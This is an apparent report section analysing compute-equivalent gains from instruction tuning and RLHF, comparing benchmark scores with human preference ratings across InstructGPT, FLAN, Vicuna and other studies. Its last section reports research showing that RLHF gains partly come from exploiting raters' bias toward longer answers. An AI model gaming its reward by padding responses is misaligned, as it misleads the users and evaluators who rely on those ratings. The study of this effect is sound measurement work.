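The clearest case is FLAN. Wei and colleagues instruction-tuned base models of five sizes and tested them on inference, commonsense and question-answering tasks kept out of the tuning data. Tuning raised the average score considerably for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered it for those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. Assuming base scores rose with size, the compute-equivalent gain was below 1 at 8 billion parameters and above 1 at 68 billion, so an average across the five sizes would not describe any of them.

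Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 tuning tasks used up the small models' capacity, while the large models had room left to learn to follow instructions in general. Parameter count can't be the whole explanation, because T0 benefited from tuning at only 3 billion parameters. The size at which tuning starts to help seems to depend on the kind of base model and the tuning data, so even a multiplier that varied with scale would apply only to one combination of the two.

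RLHF showed a similar reversal at Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. After RLHF, the small models did much worse on standard benchmarks, a loss known as an alignment tax. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained no solved examples. When it did contain them, these models did about as well as before, so their CEG was about 1.

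*Instruction Induction* (Honovich et al., 2022) gave models a few inputs and outputs, asked them to write the instruction that connected them, and tested whether that instruction worked. The largest InstructGPT model reached 65.7% of human performance, compared with 9.8% for the largest GPT-3 model. At smaller sizes, tuning brought little advantage. The large gain at the largest size has no usable CEG, because even the largest base model did so poorly that nobody could say how much more pretraining would have closed the gap.

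Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found that larger models gained less from RLHF, whereas the results above suggest that they gain more. They applied RLHF to GLM models with 9 to 200 billion parameters, using the same 32-billion-parameter reward model for each. The average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4 points for the smallest model to 1.9 for the largest. Gains also shrank with size when they used a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so the decline is not fully explained by the first reward model being smaller than the largest models it scored.

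The two sets of findings are compatible partly because they use different baselines. Hou and colleagues measured the gain over models that had already gone through supervised tuning, so their figures exclude any gain from that step. A better starting model also has less to learn from a given reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected this too in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), and observed that larger models began with higher scores but did not learn faster from the reward.

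A smaller gain in points is not necessarily a smaller gain in compute, either. To convert one into the other, one needs the slope of the untuned curve, which Hou and colleagues do not report. Suppose scores rise by 20 points per tenfold increase in compute near the 9-billion-parameter model, and by only 5 points near the 200-billion-parameter model, where the easy questions are used up. Then

$$10^{4.4/20}\approx1.7,\qquad 10^{1.9/5}\approx2.4$$

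and the larger model has the larger multiplier. With equal slopes the order would be the other way round. The study is good evidence that RLHF added fewer correct answers to larger models, and leaves open what happened to the compute multiple.

### Whether compute is the right variable

Recent studies of reinforcement learning on mathematics raise a further difficulty for a single multiplier, though they bear on RLHF only by analogy because they concern checkable answers rather than human preferences. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared two models pretrained on the same 50 billion tokens, one with 1 billion parameters and the other with 4 billion. The larger model scored higher before reinforcement learning but gained no more from it. A third model, with 1 billion parameters and an additional 10 billion pretraining tokens heavy in mathematics, gained substantially more on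 the MATH benchmark than either of the others.

By the usual rule, the 4-billion-parameter model took 1.2 × 10²¹ operations to pretrain, four times as many as the original small model. The version with extra mathematics took 3.6 × 10²⁰, only 1.2 times as many. If the gain depended on pretraining compute alone, the 4-billion-parameter model should have differed most from the original, but the content of the pretraining text mattered more, at least when it matched the test. A function of compute, which Gundlach and colleagues propose, would therefore still have to assume a fixed mix of pretraining data.

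The multiplier also depends on the amount of tuning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that with more pretraining data, a model's reward grows faster with the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training are therefore partly complementary, since each is worth more when combined with the other. A fixed exchange rate would require them to be substitutes. In simulations of 400 ways to divide each budget, based on the paper's fitted formula, the best share for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget.

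Leaving tuning compute out of the CEG hardly mattered when tuning took 2% of the total. Suppose instead that a developer uses half as much compute for tuning as for pretraining, and the tuned model matches a base model with three times the pretraining compute. The CEG is 3 by the usual definition, but the gain per unit of total compute is 3/1.5, or 2.

The value of a larger model may also level off during this kind of training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. At equal tuning compute, larger models were ahead from the start among the smaller sizes. But the model with 32 billion parameters initially beat the one with 72 billion, because each of its training steps used less compute and it could take more of them. The comparison between sizes therefore depended on how long training lasted.

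### One model, several multipliers

Even at a fixed size, the multiplier can vary enormously from task to task. For Minerva, the version of PaLM with further training on scientific papers, Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve to each of four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | CEG from further training |
|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 1,700 |
| OCWCourses, university science problems | 67 |
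| GSM8K, school mathematics | 5 |
| MMLU-STEM, science and mathematics exams | 5 |

Minerva's training resembled further pretraining more than instruction tuning, and the two highest figures rest on doubtful extrapolation. But the fits alone can't explain such a wide spread. A direct comparison with the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which needs no fitted curve, puts the gain on MATH above 67. On GSM8K, even the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored slightly below that PaLM model, so the gain there is below 9.

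RLHF can raise a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on another in the same run. Hou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model using a 32-billion-parameter reward model and four responses per prompt. Its score rose from 48.2% to 53.5% on MATH and from 27.8% to 32.6% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but fell from 71.4% to 70.4% on MMLU. If larger models do better on all three benchmarks, the CEG over the supervised model was above 1 on MATH and GPQA and slightly below 1 on MMLU.

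The multiplier also depends on how a test counts success. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* distinguishes pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, from pass@k, the share it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Reinforcement learning contributed more directly to pass@1, while pass@k was more sensitive to pretraining. The same tuning on the same problems would therefore tend to have a higher CEG when the model gets one attempt than when it gets many. This fits the view that tuning makes existing abilities more reliable, and it means that naming a benchmark is not enough to specify a multiplier.

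### Stating the scale and the task

Defenders of the CEG can accept nearly all of this. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the CEG may vary with scale, so they calculate each gain at the model size used in the original experiment and avoid extrapolating to larger models. They also warn that a CEG of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because pretraining tends to help with more kinds of task.

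A CEG stated in this way no longer has to be constant across scales or tasks, but it still needs a base curve that rises around the score in question. The phrase "at a stated scale" is also ambiguous unless one specifies which model's scale is meant. In the worked case, the CEG at 100 units was 3.2 if the tuned model had 100 units and 2.2 if the base model did. Giving the score removes the ambiguity because each score corresponds to one ratio. To score 45, the base model needs 316 units and the tuned model needs 100. To score 40, they need 100 and 46.

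A multiplier also needs a stated baseline. In an extreme case from Gundlach and colleagues, one series of models appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs but nothing compared with ordinary transformers. For tuning, the baseline could be the base model with or without a good prompt, or a model after supervised tuning. The URIAL results for Llama-2 showed how much a good prompt can change the answer.

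When the score, task and baseline are fixed, the CEG is a good answer to a narrow question, such as whether a company should tune its existing model or pretrain a bigger one. The objection that no meaningful number exists fails in this case. But the CEG's defenders give up the use that attracted forecasters, who want to apply a gain measured on one generation of models to the next.

### Averaging over benchmarks

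Another reply is that individual estimates are noisy but informative together. Davidson and colleagues argue this about the whole range of techniques they survey. Averaging reduces the influence of a single odd benchmark or poor fit. If researchers chose the set of tests beforehand, it can also answer the complaint that they picked a favourable one.

Minerva's four multipliers vary so widely that the result depends heavily on the type of average. The arithmetic mean is 444. The geometric mean, the natural choice for multipliers, is 41, or 12 without MATH. The median is 36, taking the midpoint of the two middle values. None of these is wrong, but they are meaningful only for a particular choice of tasks and weights. A company could weight tasks by how often its customers bring them, while a regulator worried about one dangerous ability would want the figure for that ability alone.

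Flat baselines also complicate averaging. If a benchmark has no finite CEG, the mean is infinite unless that benchmark is left out, and leaving it out discards some of the tasks where tuning may matter most. A median still works with a few such benchmarks, because it depends only on the order of the values. Neither a mean nor a median removes a bias that all the estimates share. Davidson and colleagues suspect that researchers are more likely to report a comparison with a larger model when it makes their method look good, so the published gains may be too high overall.

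### Using a combined index

Instead of averaging multipliers, one can combine the scores first and calculate a single multiplier from the result. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-developed tool for this. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, working out their relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one of them. A model ranks higher if it does well on harder benchmarks, and two models need not have taken the same tests. For each benchmark, an S-shaped curve converts the index back into an expected score. In its simplest form such a curve is

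$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's capability, $b$ the difficulty of the benchmark and $a$ the steepness of the curve.

The index avoids a problem with measuring gains in percentage points. Suppose tuning raises $a(\theta-b)$ by 1. A model that scored 10% will score 23%, one that scored 50% will score 73%, and one that scored 95% will score 98%. The gains are 13, 23 and 3 points, although capability rises by the same amount each time. If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the CEG is also the same in all three cases. Shrinking gains like those of Hou and colleagues could therefore be partly an effect of the percentage scale. For this reason Ho prefers the index, or the logarithm of how long a task a model can complete, to raw benchmark scores when modeling capability as a straight line against compute.

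The index mainly helps with extrapolation. An exact CEG compares two models with equal scores, and equal percentages on one benchmark stay equal after any such conversion. But exact matches are rare, and a line fitted to index values is less likely to go wrong than one fitted to percentages that are about to level off. The index also includes tests of very different difficulty, so it can keep rising after a single benchmark has reached its ceiling, which is one common cause of a flat baseline.

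Whether a single index suits tuning is less certain. The case for one is that models good at one test tend to be good at others. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation across 17 benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. But the models compared differ in pretraining, size and age as well as tuning, so these figures do not show that tuning one model moves all its scores together. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, tuning raised the score on MATH and slightly lowered the score on MMLU, which an index would combine into one modest improvement.

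The index also does not force the gain to be the same at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, assumes no relationship between capability and training compute, so researchers can use the index to test the idea of a single multiplier without presupposing the answer. They would have to place base models of several sizes and their tuned versions on the scale, then check whether the lines for the two groups are parallel. The index is not yet well suited to this test. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that Epoch AI prioritizes the most advanced models and that coverage of smaller ones is spottier, but researchers can most easily afford a full range of sizes among smaller models.

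*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* is a variant that uses several axes, and its developers have particular doubts about putting humans and AI systems on a single axis. An index of this kind could give tuning a separate multiplier for each axis at a stated level of capability. It would still pool many tests, but a gain in one area would not hide a loss in another.

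## Whether preference ratings and benchmark scores agree for the same models

OpenAI tested the same InstructGPT and GPT-3 models with human labelers and on public benchmarks, so the two kinds of measurement can be compared directly. The labelers preferred the tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the base GPT-3 with 175 billion. Most of the benchmarks favor the large base model instead. It beats the small tuned one on all eight tests of classification, question answering, common sense and translation that Ouyang and colleagues report, with or without solved examples in the prompt. For the small model, the preference result therefore implies a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 130, while these eight benchmarks imply one below 130.

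### InstructGPT's benchmark scores as multiples of compute

OpenAI tested base models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text, so size can stand in for compute. Suppose a tuned model of size $N$ has a score $P$ that falls between the scores $P_1$ and $P_2$ of base models with sizes $N_1$ and $N_2$. A straight line between those two, against the logarithm of size, gives the size $N'$ of the matching base model:

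$$N'=N_1\left(\frac{N_2}{N_1}\right)^{\frac{P-P_1}{P_2-P_1}},\qquad \text{CEG}=\frac{N'}{N}$$

On SST, a test of classifying snippets from film reviews as positive or negative, the base models scored 59.2%, 61.6% and 89.8% without solved examples, and the small tuned model scored 81.2%. That is about 70% of the way from the second base score to the third, so a base model with the same score would have about 63 billion parameters. Dividing that by the tuned model's 1.3 billion parameters gives a CEG of 48.

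The gain disappears with 15 solved examples in the prompt: the small base model scores 84.2% and its tuned version 83.8%. The other multiples in this table come from the same calculation, because Ouyang and colleagues published only the scores. SST and HellaSwag scores are percentages of correct answers, translation scores are BLEU, and the rest measure word overlap with a reference answer.

| Benchmark | Solved examples | Base, 1.3 / 6 / 175 billion | Tuned, 1.3 / 175 billion | CEG at 1.3 billion | CEG at 175 billion |
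|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment) | No | 59.2 / 61.6 / 89.8 | 81.2 / 90.0 | 48 | About 1 |
| SST | Yes | 84.2 / 93.0 / 94.4 | 83.8 / 93.8 | About 1 | 0.2 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | No | 54.9 / 67.3 / 78.1 | 55.2 / 80.7 | 1.0 | Above 1 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 55.0 / 67.7 / 79.1 | 55.9 / 82.0 | 1.1 | Above 1 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | No | 32.1 / 38.2 / 42.6 | 35.0 / 41.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
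| QuAC | Yes | 36.0 / 41.8 / 45.4 | 39.4 / 47.0 | 2.5 | Above 1 |
| SQuADv2 (questions on a passage) | No | 52.0 / 58.7 / 64.3 | 45.5 / 59.9 | Below 1 | 0.07 |
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 58.9 / 62.3 / 69.8 | 58.3 / 69.9 | About 1 | About 1 |
| French to English | No | 30.7 / 35.0 / 38.9 | 25.8 / 34.3 | Below 1 | 0.03 |
| French to English | Yes | 31.4 / 35.5 / 39.9 | 27.7 / 36.8 | Below 1 | 0.09 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | No | 17.7 / 20.0 / 27.5 | 14.7 / 15.2 | Below 1 | Below 1/135 |
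| DROP | Yes | 25.4 / 30.1 / 35.3 | 23.9 / 33.3 | Below 1 | 0.3 |

In the most extreme case, DROP, the tuned model with 175 billion parameters scores below the base model with 1.3 billion when the prompt has no examples. The method that turned the labelers' preference into a gain of more than 130-fold therefore gives a loss of more than 130-fold here. Most of this loss probably came from answer format, as did most of the gain on SST, since a small amount of tuning cannot plausibly have wiped out 99% of GPT-3's pretraining. DROP's reference answers are only a few words long, so a correct answer written as a full sentence loses points. Adding four solved passages to the prompt, which show the expected format, more than doubles the tuned model's score and raises the CEG to 0.3.

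With solved examples, every multiple in the table that has a definite value lies between 0.09 and 2.5. Some of these are imprecise. Base scores on SST are near the ceiling and hardly rise with size, so a difference of about five answers out of 872 is enough to produce the 0.2 at 175 billion parameters. HellaSwag has more than 10,000 questions and gives a steadier result. The CEG without examples is 1.0 for the smallest model and 1.7 for the 6-billion-parameter model, and extending the line to the largest gives about 2.2.

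The table leaves out two of the eight benchmarks because they have too few questions. WSC, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, has 104. Without examples in the prompt, its CEG is 29 at 1.3 billion parameters and 0.3 at 6 billion, and the figure of 29 depends on 13 questions.

Preference ratings and benchmark scores disagree most for two tuned versions of the 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning for only one of them, and labelers rated the two about equally. On SQuADv2 with solved examples in the prompt, the version with the added text scored 69.9, level with the base model, which gives a CEG of about 1. The other version scored 52.0, below even the smallest base model, so its CEG is less than 1/135.

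### The three benchmarks with gains above 130

Davidson and colleagues name three benchmarks on which the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3. By their method, this implies a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 130. Two are summarisation tests, CNN/DM for news articles and TLDR for Reddit posts. The third is TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

The two summarisation results are probably one result reported twice. For each of the twelve models, OpenAI's table gives the same score on both tests, to three decimal places. The tests use different data (2,354 articles and 2,500 posts), so the match can hardly be a coincidence. Presumably someone copied one row over the other, and the table doesn't show which test the scores belong to.

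They are scores on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the word sequence in a summary also appears in a reference summary. The base models score 0.182, 0.197 and 0.196, and the smallest tuned model scores 0.214. Tuning did raise the score, but the multiple depends almost entirely on how one draws the base curve:

| Base models used for the line | CEG of the tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters |
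|---|---|
| 1.3 and 6 billion | 26 |
| 1.3 and 175 billion | About 70,000 |
| 6 and 175 billion | None, because the score falls with size |

Human judgements of summaries also favour the tuned model. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), evaluators compared model summaries of 100 Reddit posts with the summaries the users had written themselves. They preferred the largest InstructGPT's summary to the user's 35% of the time, and the largest GPT-3's 19% of the time. Tuning therefore improved summaries by both measures, and only the size of the multiple is uncertain.

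The CEG on TruthfulQA depends on the score and prompt used. The benchmark has one score for true answers and another for answers that are both true and informative, because a model can avoid all falsehoods by declining to answer. OpenAI used a prompt with six sample questions and answers, and also an instruction to answer "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

| Score | Prompt | Base, 1.3 / 6 / 175 billion | Tuned, 1.3 billion |
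|---|---|---|---|
| True | Sample questions | 31.2% / 22.0% / 28.4% | 29.7% |
| True | Instruction | 34.0% / 41.4% / 57.0% | 35.5% |
| True and informative | Sample questions | 19.3% / 18.6% / 25.1% | 28.5% |
| True and informative | Instruction | 21.2% / 21.2% / 22.6% | 33.9% |

In the first row, the small tuned model scores higher than the largest base model but lower than its own base model. Comparing it with the largest base model gives a CEG above 130, while comparing it with its own base model gives a loss. Both differences are about as large as the sampling error of a single score on 817 questions, which is 1.6 points. In the second row, where base scores do rise with size, the CEG is 1.4.

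The bottom two rows are better evidence of an improvement, because the small tuned model beats its own base model by 9 and 13 points. But base scores in those rows rise so little with size that almost any real improvement would also beat the largest base model. The larger tuned models did much better: with the sample questions, the 175-billion-parameter model gave true answers 71.2% of the time, more than twice the rate of any base model. Tuning clearly made that model more truthful, and it looks unlikely that any amount of extra pretraining would have done the same in this family.

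The smallest model gave true answers to the sample-question prompt 29.7% of the time when its reinforcement learning included pretraining text, and 54.6% of the time without it. Adding that text protected SQuADv2 scores but seems to have removed most of the model's improvement in truthfulness.

### Raters' view of models tuned on benchmark tasks

OpenAI also tested how labelers rate models tuned on academic tasks. It tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two collections of such tasks that had raised benchmark scores for Google and BigScience, using about a million examples of each. From each run, OpenAI kept the version that its reward model scored highest, which should have improved the labelers' ratings.

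Labelers rated the FLAN and T0 versions of GPT-3 above plain GPT-3, about level with GPT-3 given a good prompt, and below the model tuned on written demonstrations. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on preference was therefore about 1 relative to a well-prompted base model. In direct comparisons, labelers chose InstructGPT over the FLAN version 78% of the time and over the T0 version 79% of the time. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the reward model's score for the FLAN version stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

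Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement, both about the prompts. Academic datasets favour tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification, but these tasks were a small part of what OpenAI's customers wanted. The datasets' inputs are also less varied than real requests. Preference tests and benchmarks usually have different prompts as well as different graders, so a disagreement between them does not by itself mean that raters overlook ability.

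Scheurer and colleagues tested something closer to a customer's request that still had an exact answer. They gave models a sentence containing up to ten offensive words and told them to remove up to three particular ones. A response counted only if it matched the target sentence exactly. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 at the two larger sizes, which the researchers had to estimate because OpenAI does not disclose them:

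| Estimated size | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% | 0.5 |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% | 0.7 |

The gap at the largest size is within about two standard errors, so the CEG there could be 1. This is only one artificial task, but it suggests that the gain of more than 130 in "instruction following" does not extend to every instruction.

### Models tuned to imitate ChatGPT

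After ChatGPT came out, many developers tuned small open models on its responses, and some reported results nearly as good as the original. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) examined this by tuning GPT-2 and LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' responses to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which, and judged about 70% of the imitation models' responses to be as good or better.

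On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the same kind of tuning made LLaMA worse. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Tuning data | LLaMA, 7 billion | LLaMA, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions similar to those in the test | 22 | 27 |

After tuning on the broad collection, the larger model scored below the smaller base model, which had used about half as much pretraining compute, so the CEG of this tuning is below about 0.5. Tuning on the 6,000 similar questions, which ChatGPT wrote and answered, raised the smaller model's score above the larger base model's, so the CEG of that tuning is above 1.9. The second figure is weak evidence about held-out tasks because the model had practiced on the kind of question in the test. The paper states in one place that the test prompt contained three solved examples and in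 another that it contained none, so it is unclear how much help the base models had.

Gudibande and colleagues found that raters' scores and benchmark scores both rose with the size of the base model. As they added imitation data, raters' scores quickly levelled off and benchmark scores did not improve. They conclude that the best way to improve open models is to build better base models, and that raters had mistaken the models' imitation of ChatGPT's style for ChatGPT's accuracy.

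Gudibande and colleagues' finding that broad imitation brings no benchmark gains does not hold everywhere. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) covers LLaMA models tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of users' ChatGPT conversations that Gudibande and colleagues also used. Excluding ties, GPT-4's grades on MT-Bench agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

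| Model | Tuning tokens | MMLU, five solved examples | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | None | 35.2% | 2.74 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | None | 47.0% | 2.61 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 4.4 million | 40.1% | 4.54 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion, 3,000 chosen conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3% | 5.95 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 184 million | 44.1% | 6.04 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 370 million | 47.1% | 6.00 |

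Tuning on three thousand conversations gave a CEG of only 1.1 on MMLU. Tuning on 77 times as much data raised the MMLU score to that of the larger base model, a CEG of about 1.9, but didn't improve the MT-Bench score any further. The MT-Bench gain can't be expressed as a CEG, because the larger base model scores slightly lower on that test than the smaller one. Alpaca and the first Vicuna model used similar amounts of data, and each scores higher than the other on one of the two tests.

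Gudibande and colleagues also included five solved examples in their MMLU prompts, so the prompt does not explain why their models failed to improve, but the mix of conversations or the training settings may. A model can learn a conversational style very quickly, and whether its benchmark scores then rise, fall or stay level depends on the rest of the tuning.

### Fourteen tuned versions of one base model

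In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 12 instruction datasets and two mixtures, varying only the data, and gave every version the same tests. One was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of OpenAI's DaVinci003. The paper also gives MMLU scores for the untuned LLaMA models. The next larger one scored 54.6% and had 3.5 times the training compute of the 13-billion-parameter model, so one can convert the MMLU scores into multiples of training compute.

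| Tuning data | MMLU, no examples | CEG on MMLU | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 1 | Not tested |
| FLAN V2, academic tasks | 50.6% | 2.3 | 3.2% |
| ShareGPT, ChatGPT conversations | 49.3% | 2.0 | 70.5% |
| GPT4-Alpaca, responses by GPT-4 | 46.9% | 1.6 | 63.1% |
| Open Assistant, written by people | 43.3% | 1.1 | 58.1% |

The version trained on FLAN data had the best MMLU score of all fourteen and the worst win rate. This agrees with OpenAI's result for GPT-3 and adds benchmark scores, which OpenAI had not published for its own FLAN version. The version trained on ShareGPT data did well on both measures, so they do not always conflict.

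Across the fourteen versions, the correlation between MMLU and the win rate is 0.28, and it drops to 0.12 without the dataset that did worst on MMLU. The win rate's correlation is 0.74 with a coding test and −0.61 with TyDiQA, which asks questions in 11 languages. Choosing among these datasets by win rate alone would therefore tend to produce a model that is better at coding but worse at answering questions in other languages.

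Wang and colleagues did not run the untuned models on AlpacaEval because those models follow instructions so poorly without a good prompt, so there is no CEG on preference to compare with the 2.3. But AlpacaEval and MMLU ranked two of their tuned models in opposite orders. A model with 7 billion parameters, tuned on a mixture that included responses by OpenAI models, had an AlpacaEval win rate of 48.6% and scored 44.8% on MMLU. One with 65 billion parameters, tuned only on data from people, had a win rate of 43.4% and scored 60.4% on MMLU. The larger model had about 14 times the pretraining compute.

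When 18 expert annotators judged each response on its own, they also put the larger model ahead, finding that it more often answered the request without significant errors or repetition. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from asking which of two responses is better instead of whether each is good enough.

### Why preferences and benchmarks still correlate across models

Preference ratings and benchmark scores usually agree well when the models differ in size. The most detailed study is *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025). It compared human ratings of the four Llama 2 chat models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the models' scores on 160 benchmarks. For the ratings, more than 2,000 people compared the models' responses with those of GPT-3.5 on over 11,000 single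 prompts and 2,000 longer conversations.

Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings. Ratings on safety and on adversarial prompts tended to go down as benchmark scores went up, and ratings of language assistance and open question answering were largely unrelated to benchmark scores. Schaeffer and colleagues could also predict one model's human ratings fairly well from the benchmark scores and ratings of the other three.

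With only four models, two unrelated measures with normally distributed scores would show a correlation stronger than 0.9, positive or negative, about one time in ten. The researchers warn against reading too much into their predictions, but they do attribute the correlations to three underlying factors, which is the most that any set of four models could give. Still, chance cannot account for agreement across so many benchmarks. All four models had the same pretraining data and the same kind of tuning, and differed mainly in size. The larger models did better on most tests, and people also rated them higher.

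In Wang and colleagues' results, the correlation between MMLU and the win rate is 0.96 across LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters tuned on the same data. Across LLaMA models of the same size tuned on different data, it is 0.28, as given above.

A simple model explains how both can be true. Let $x$ be the logarithm of a model's pretraining compute, and let tuning add $u$ to its benchmark score and $v$ to its preference score:

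$$\text{benchmark}=ax+u,\qquad \text{preference}=bx+v$$

If $u$ and $v$ are unrelated to each other and to $x$, the correlation across a group of models is

$$r=\frac{ab\,\sigma_x^2}{\sqrt{(a^2\sigma_x^2+\sigma_u^2)(b^2\sigma_x^2+\sigma_v^2)}}$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. Suppose both scores rise by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, compute varies with a standard deviation of one tenfold step, and the effects of tuning have standard deviations of 5 points. Then $r$ is 100/125, or 0.8, even though the effects of tuning on the two scores have nothing to do with each other. Among models with equal compute, $\sigma_x$ is zero and so is the correlation.

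A strong correlation across a leaderboard is therefore a good reason to use benchmarks as a cheap guide to which of two very different models people will prefer. Tuning could still have a different CEG on benchmarks than on preference ratings, because the CEG isolates the variation that remains when compute is held fixed.

On Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between anonymous models, developers could test several private versions and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises this practice because it rewards overfitting to the votes. The paper also includes a simulation of four models and two types of task, in which one model beat another 90% of the time on one type but only 20% on the other. The final ranking changed when the mix of tasks shifted and one model dropped out halfway. A preference score therefore depends on the prompts used, much as a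 benchmark average depends on the tests included.

The prompts also affect how well preferences reflect ability. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna won 39.7% of its comparisons on writing prompts, and GPT-3.5 won 50.9%. The gap was wider on mathematics, where Vicuna won 18.0% and GPT-3.5 won 63.8%. A preference test with more mathematics problems would probably agree more closely with the benchmarks.

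Good tuning data can improve both measures at once, so developers don't have to choose between pleasing raters and doing well on benchmarks. In *Arena Learning* (2024), repeated rounds of training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on a later version of AlpacaEval from 8.2% to 34.2%. Its average score on benchmarks including MMLU and HellaSwag rose from 57.8 to 68.1, just above that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. That larger model is tuned too, so the result doesn't give a CEG.

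## What raters reward besides correct answers

RLHF trains a model to give answers that raters prefer, and a preference test then scores the model by the same kind of judgement. Davidson and colleagues concede this about their own figure for InstructGPT, writing that raters' preference is "precisely the optimization objective" of the training.

Whether this circularity matters depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to please its users should both train and test on their judgement. But where people misjudge what they are trying to assess, training can raise the score by exploiting their errors. OpenAI's check with a second group of labelers does not rule this out, because the new raters may well share the first group's bias toward long or confident answers, even though they will not share its individual tastes.

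### Length as a share of the gain

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF comes from longer responses. They started from instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters and used three sets of preferences: people's choices between long answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and automatically generated preferences between replies in a conversation (RLCD). They sorted the responses into bands of 20 tokens and compared the reward before and after RLHF within each band. Length explains almost none of the improvement within a band. The rest of the gain comes from responses shifting into longer bands.

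They also ran RLHF with no reward model at all, using a formula that looks only at length:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the response $y$ has the target length $L$, which was between 120 and 250 tokens. In place of human raters, OpenAI models then compared each trained model's responses with those of the supervised model it started from.

| Preference data | Average length before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary RLHF | Win rate, length-only reward |
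|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 and 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 and 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The formula did as well as a reward model on two datasets and nearly as well on the third. At least one reward model had learned little besides length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that long and short answers won equally often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing.

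The 98% figure for WebGPT does not establish that nearly all of the gain was padding, because the lengths before and after RLHF hardly overlapped and few bands could be compared. In a run that kept the model closer to its starting point, length accounted for 85% of the gain. These shares also describe reward rather than preference. One variant of the WebGPT training, which rescaled the rewards, produced responses averaging 128 tokens instead of 230. The simulated raters judged it level with the ordinary version (49%), so the additional hundred tokens raised the reward but won almost no extra votes.

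Length alone did not decide the comparisons. Picking the longest of eight responses from the supervised WebGPT model gave 141 tokens and a 48% win rate, while the model trained on the length formula wrote 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for straying from the original model made the trained model lengthen its responses with more descriptive text. If so, part of the effect they measured for length came from extra content.

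### Removing length from a win rate

AlpacaEval, whose judge is also an OpenAI model, had the same weakness. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected it by fitting a regression to the judge's choices. The probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to the baseline model $b$ on instruction $x$ is

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh\frac{\Delta\text{len}}{\text{sd}(\Delta\text{len})}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

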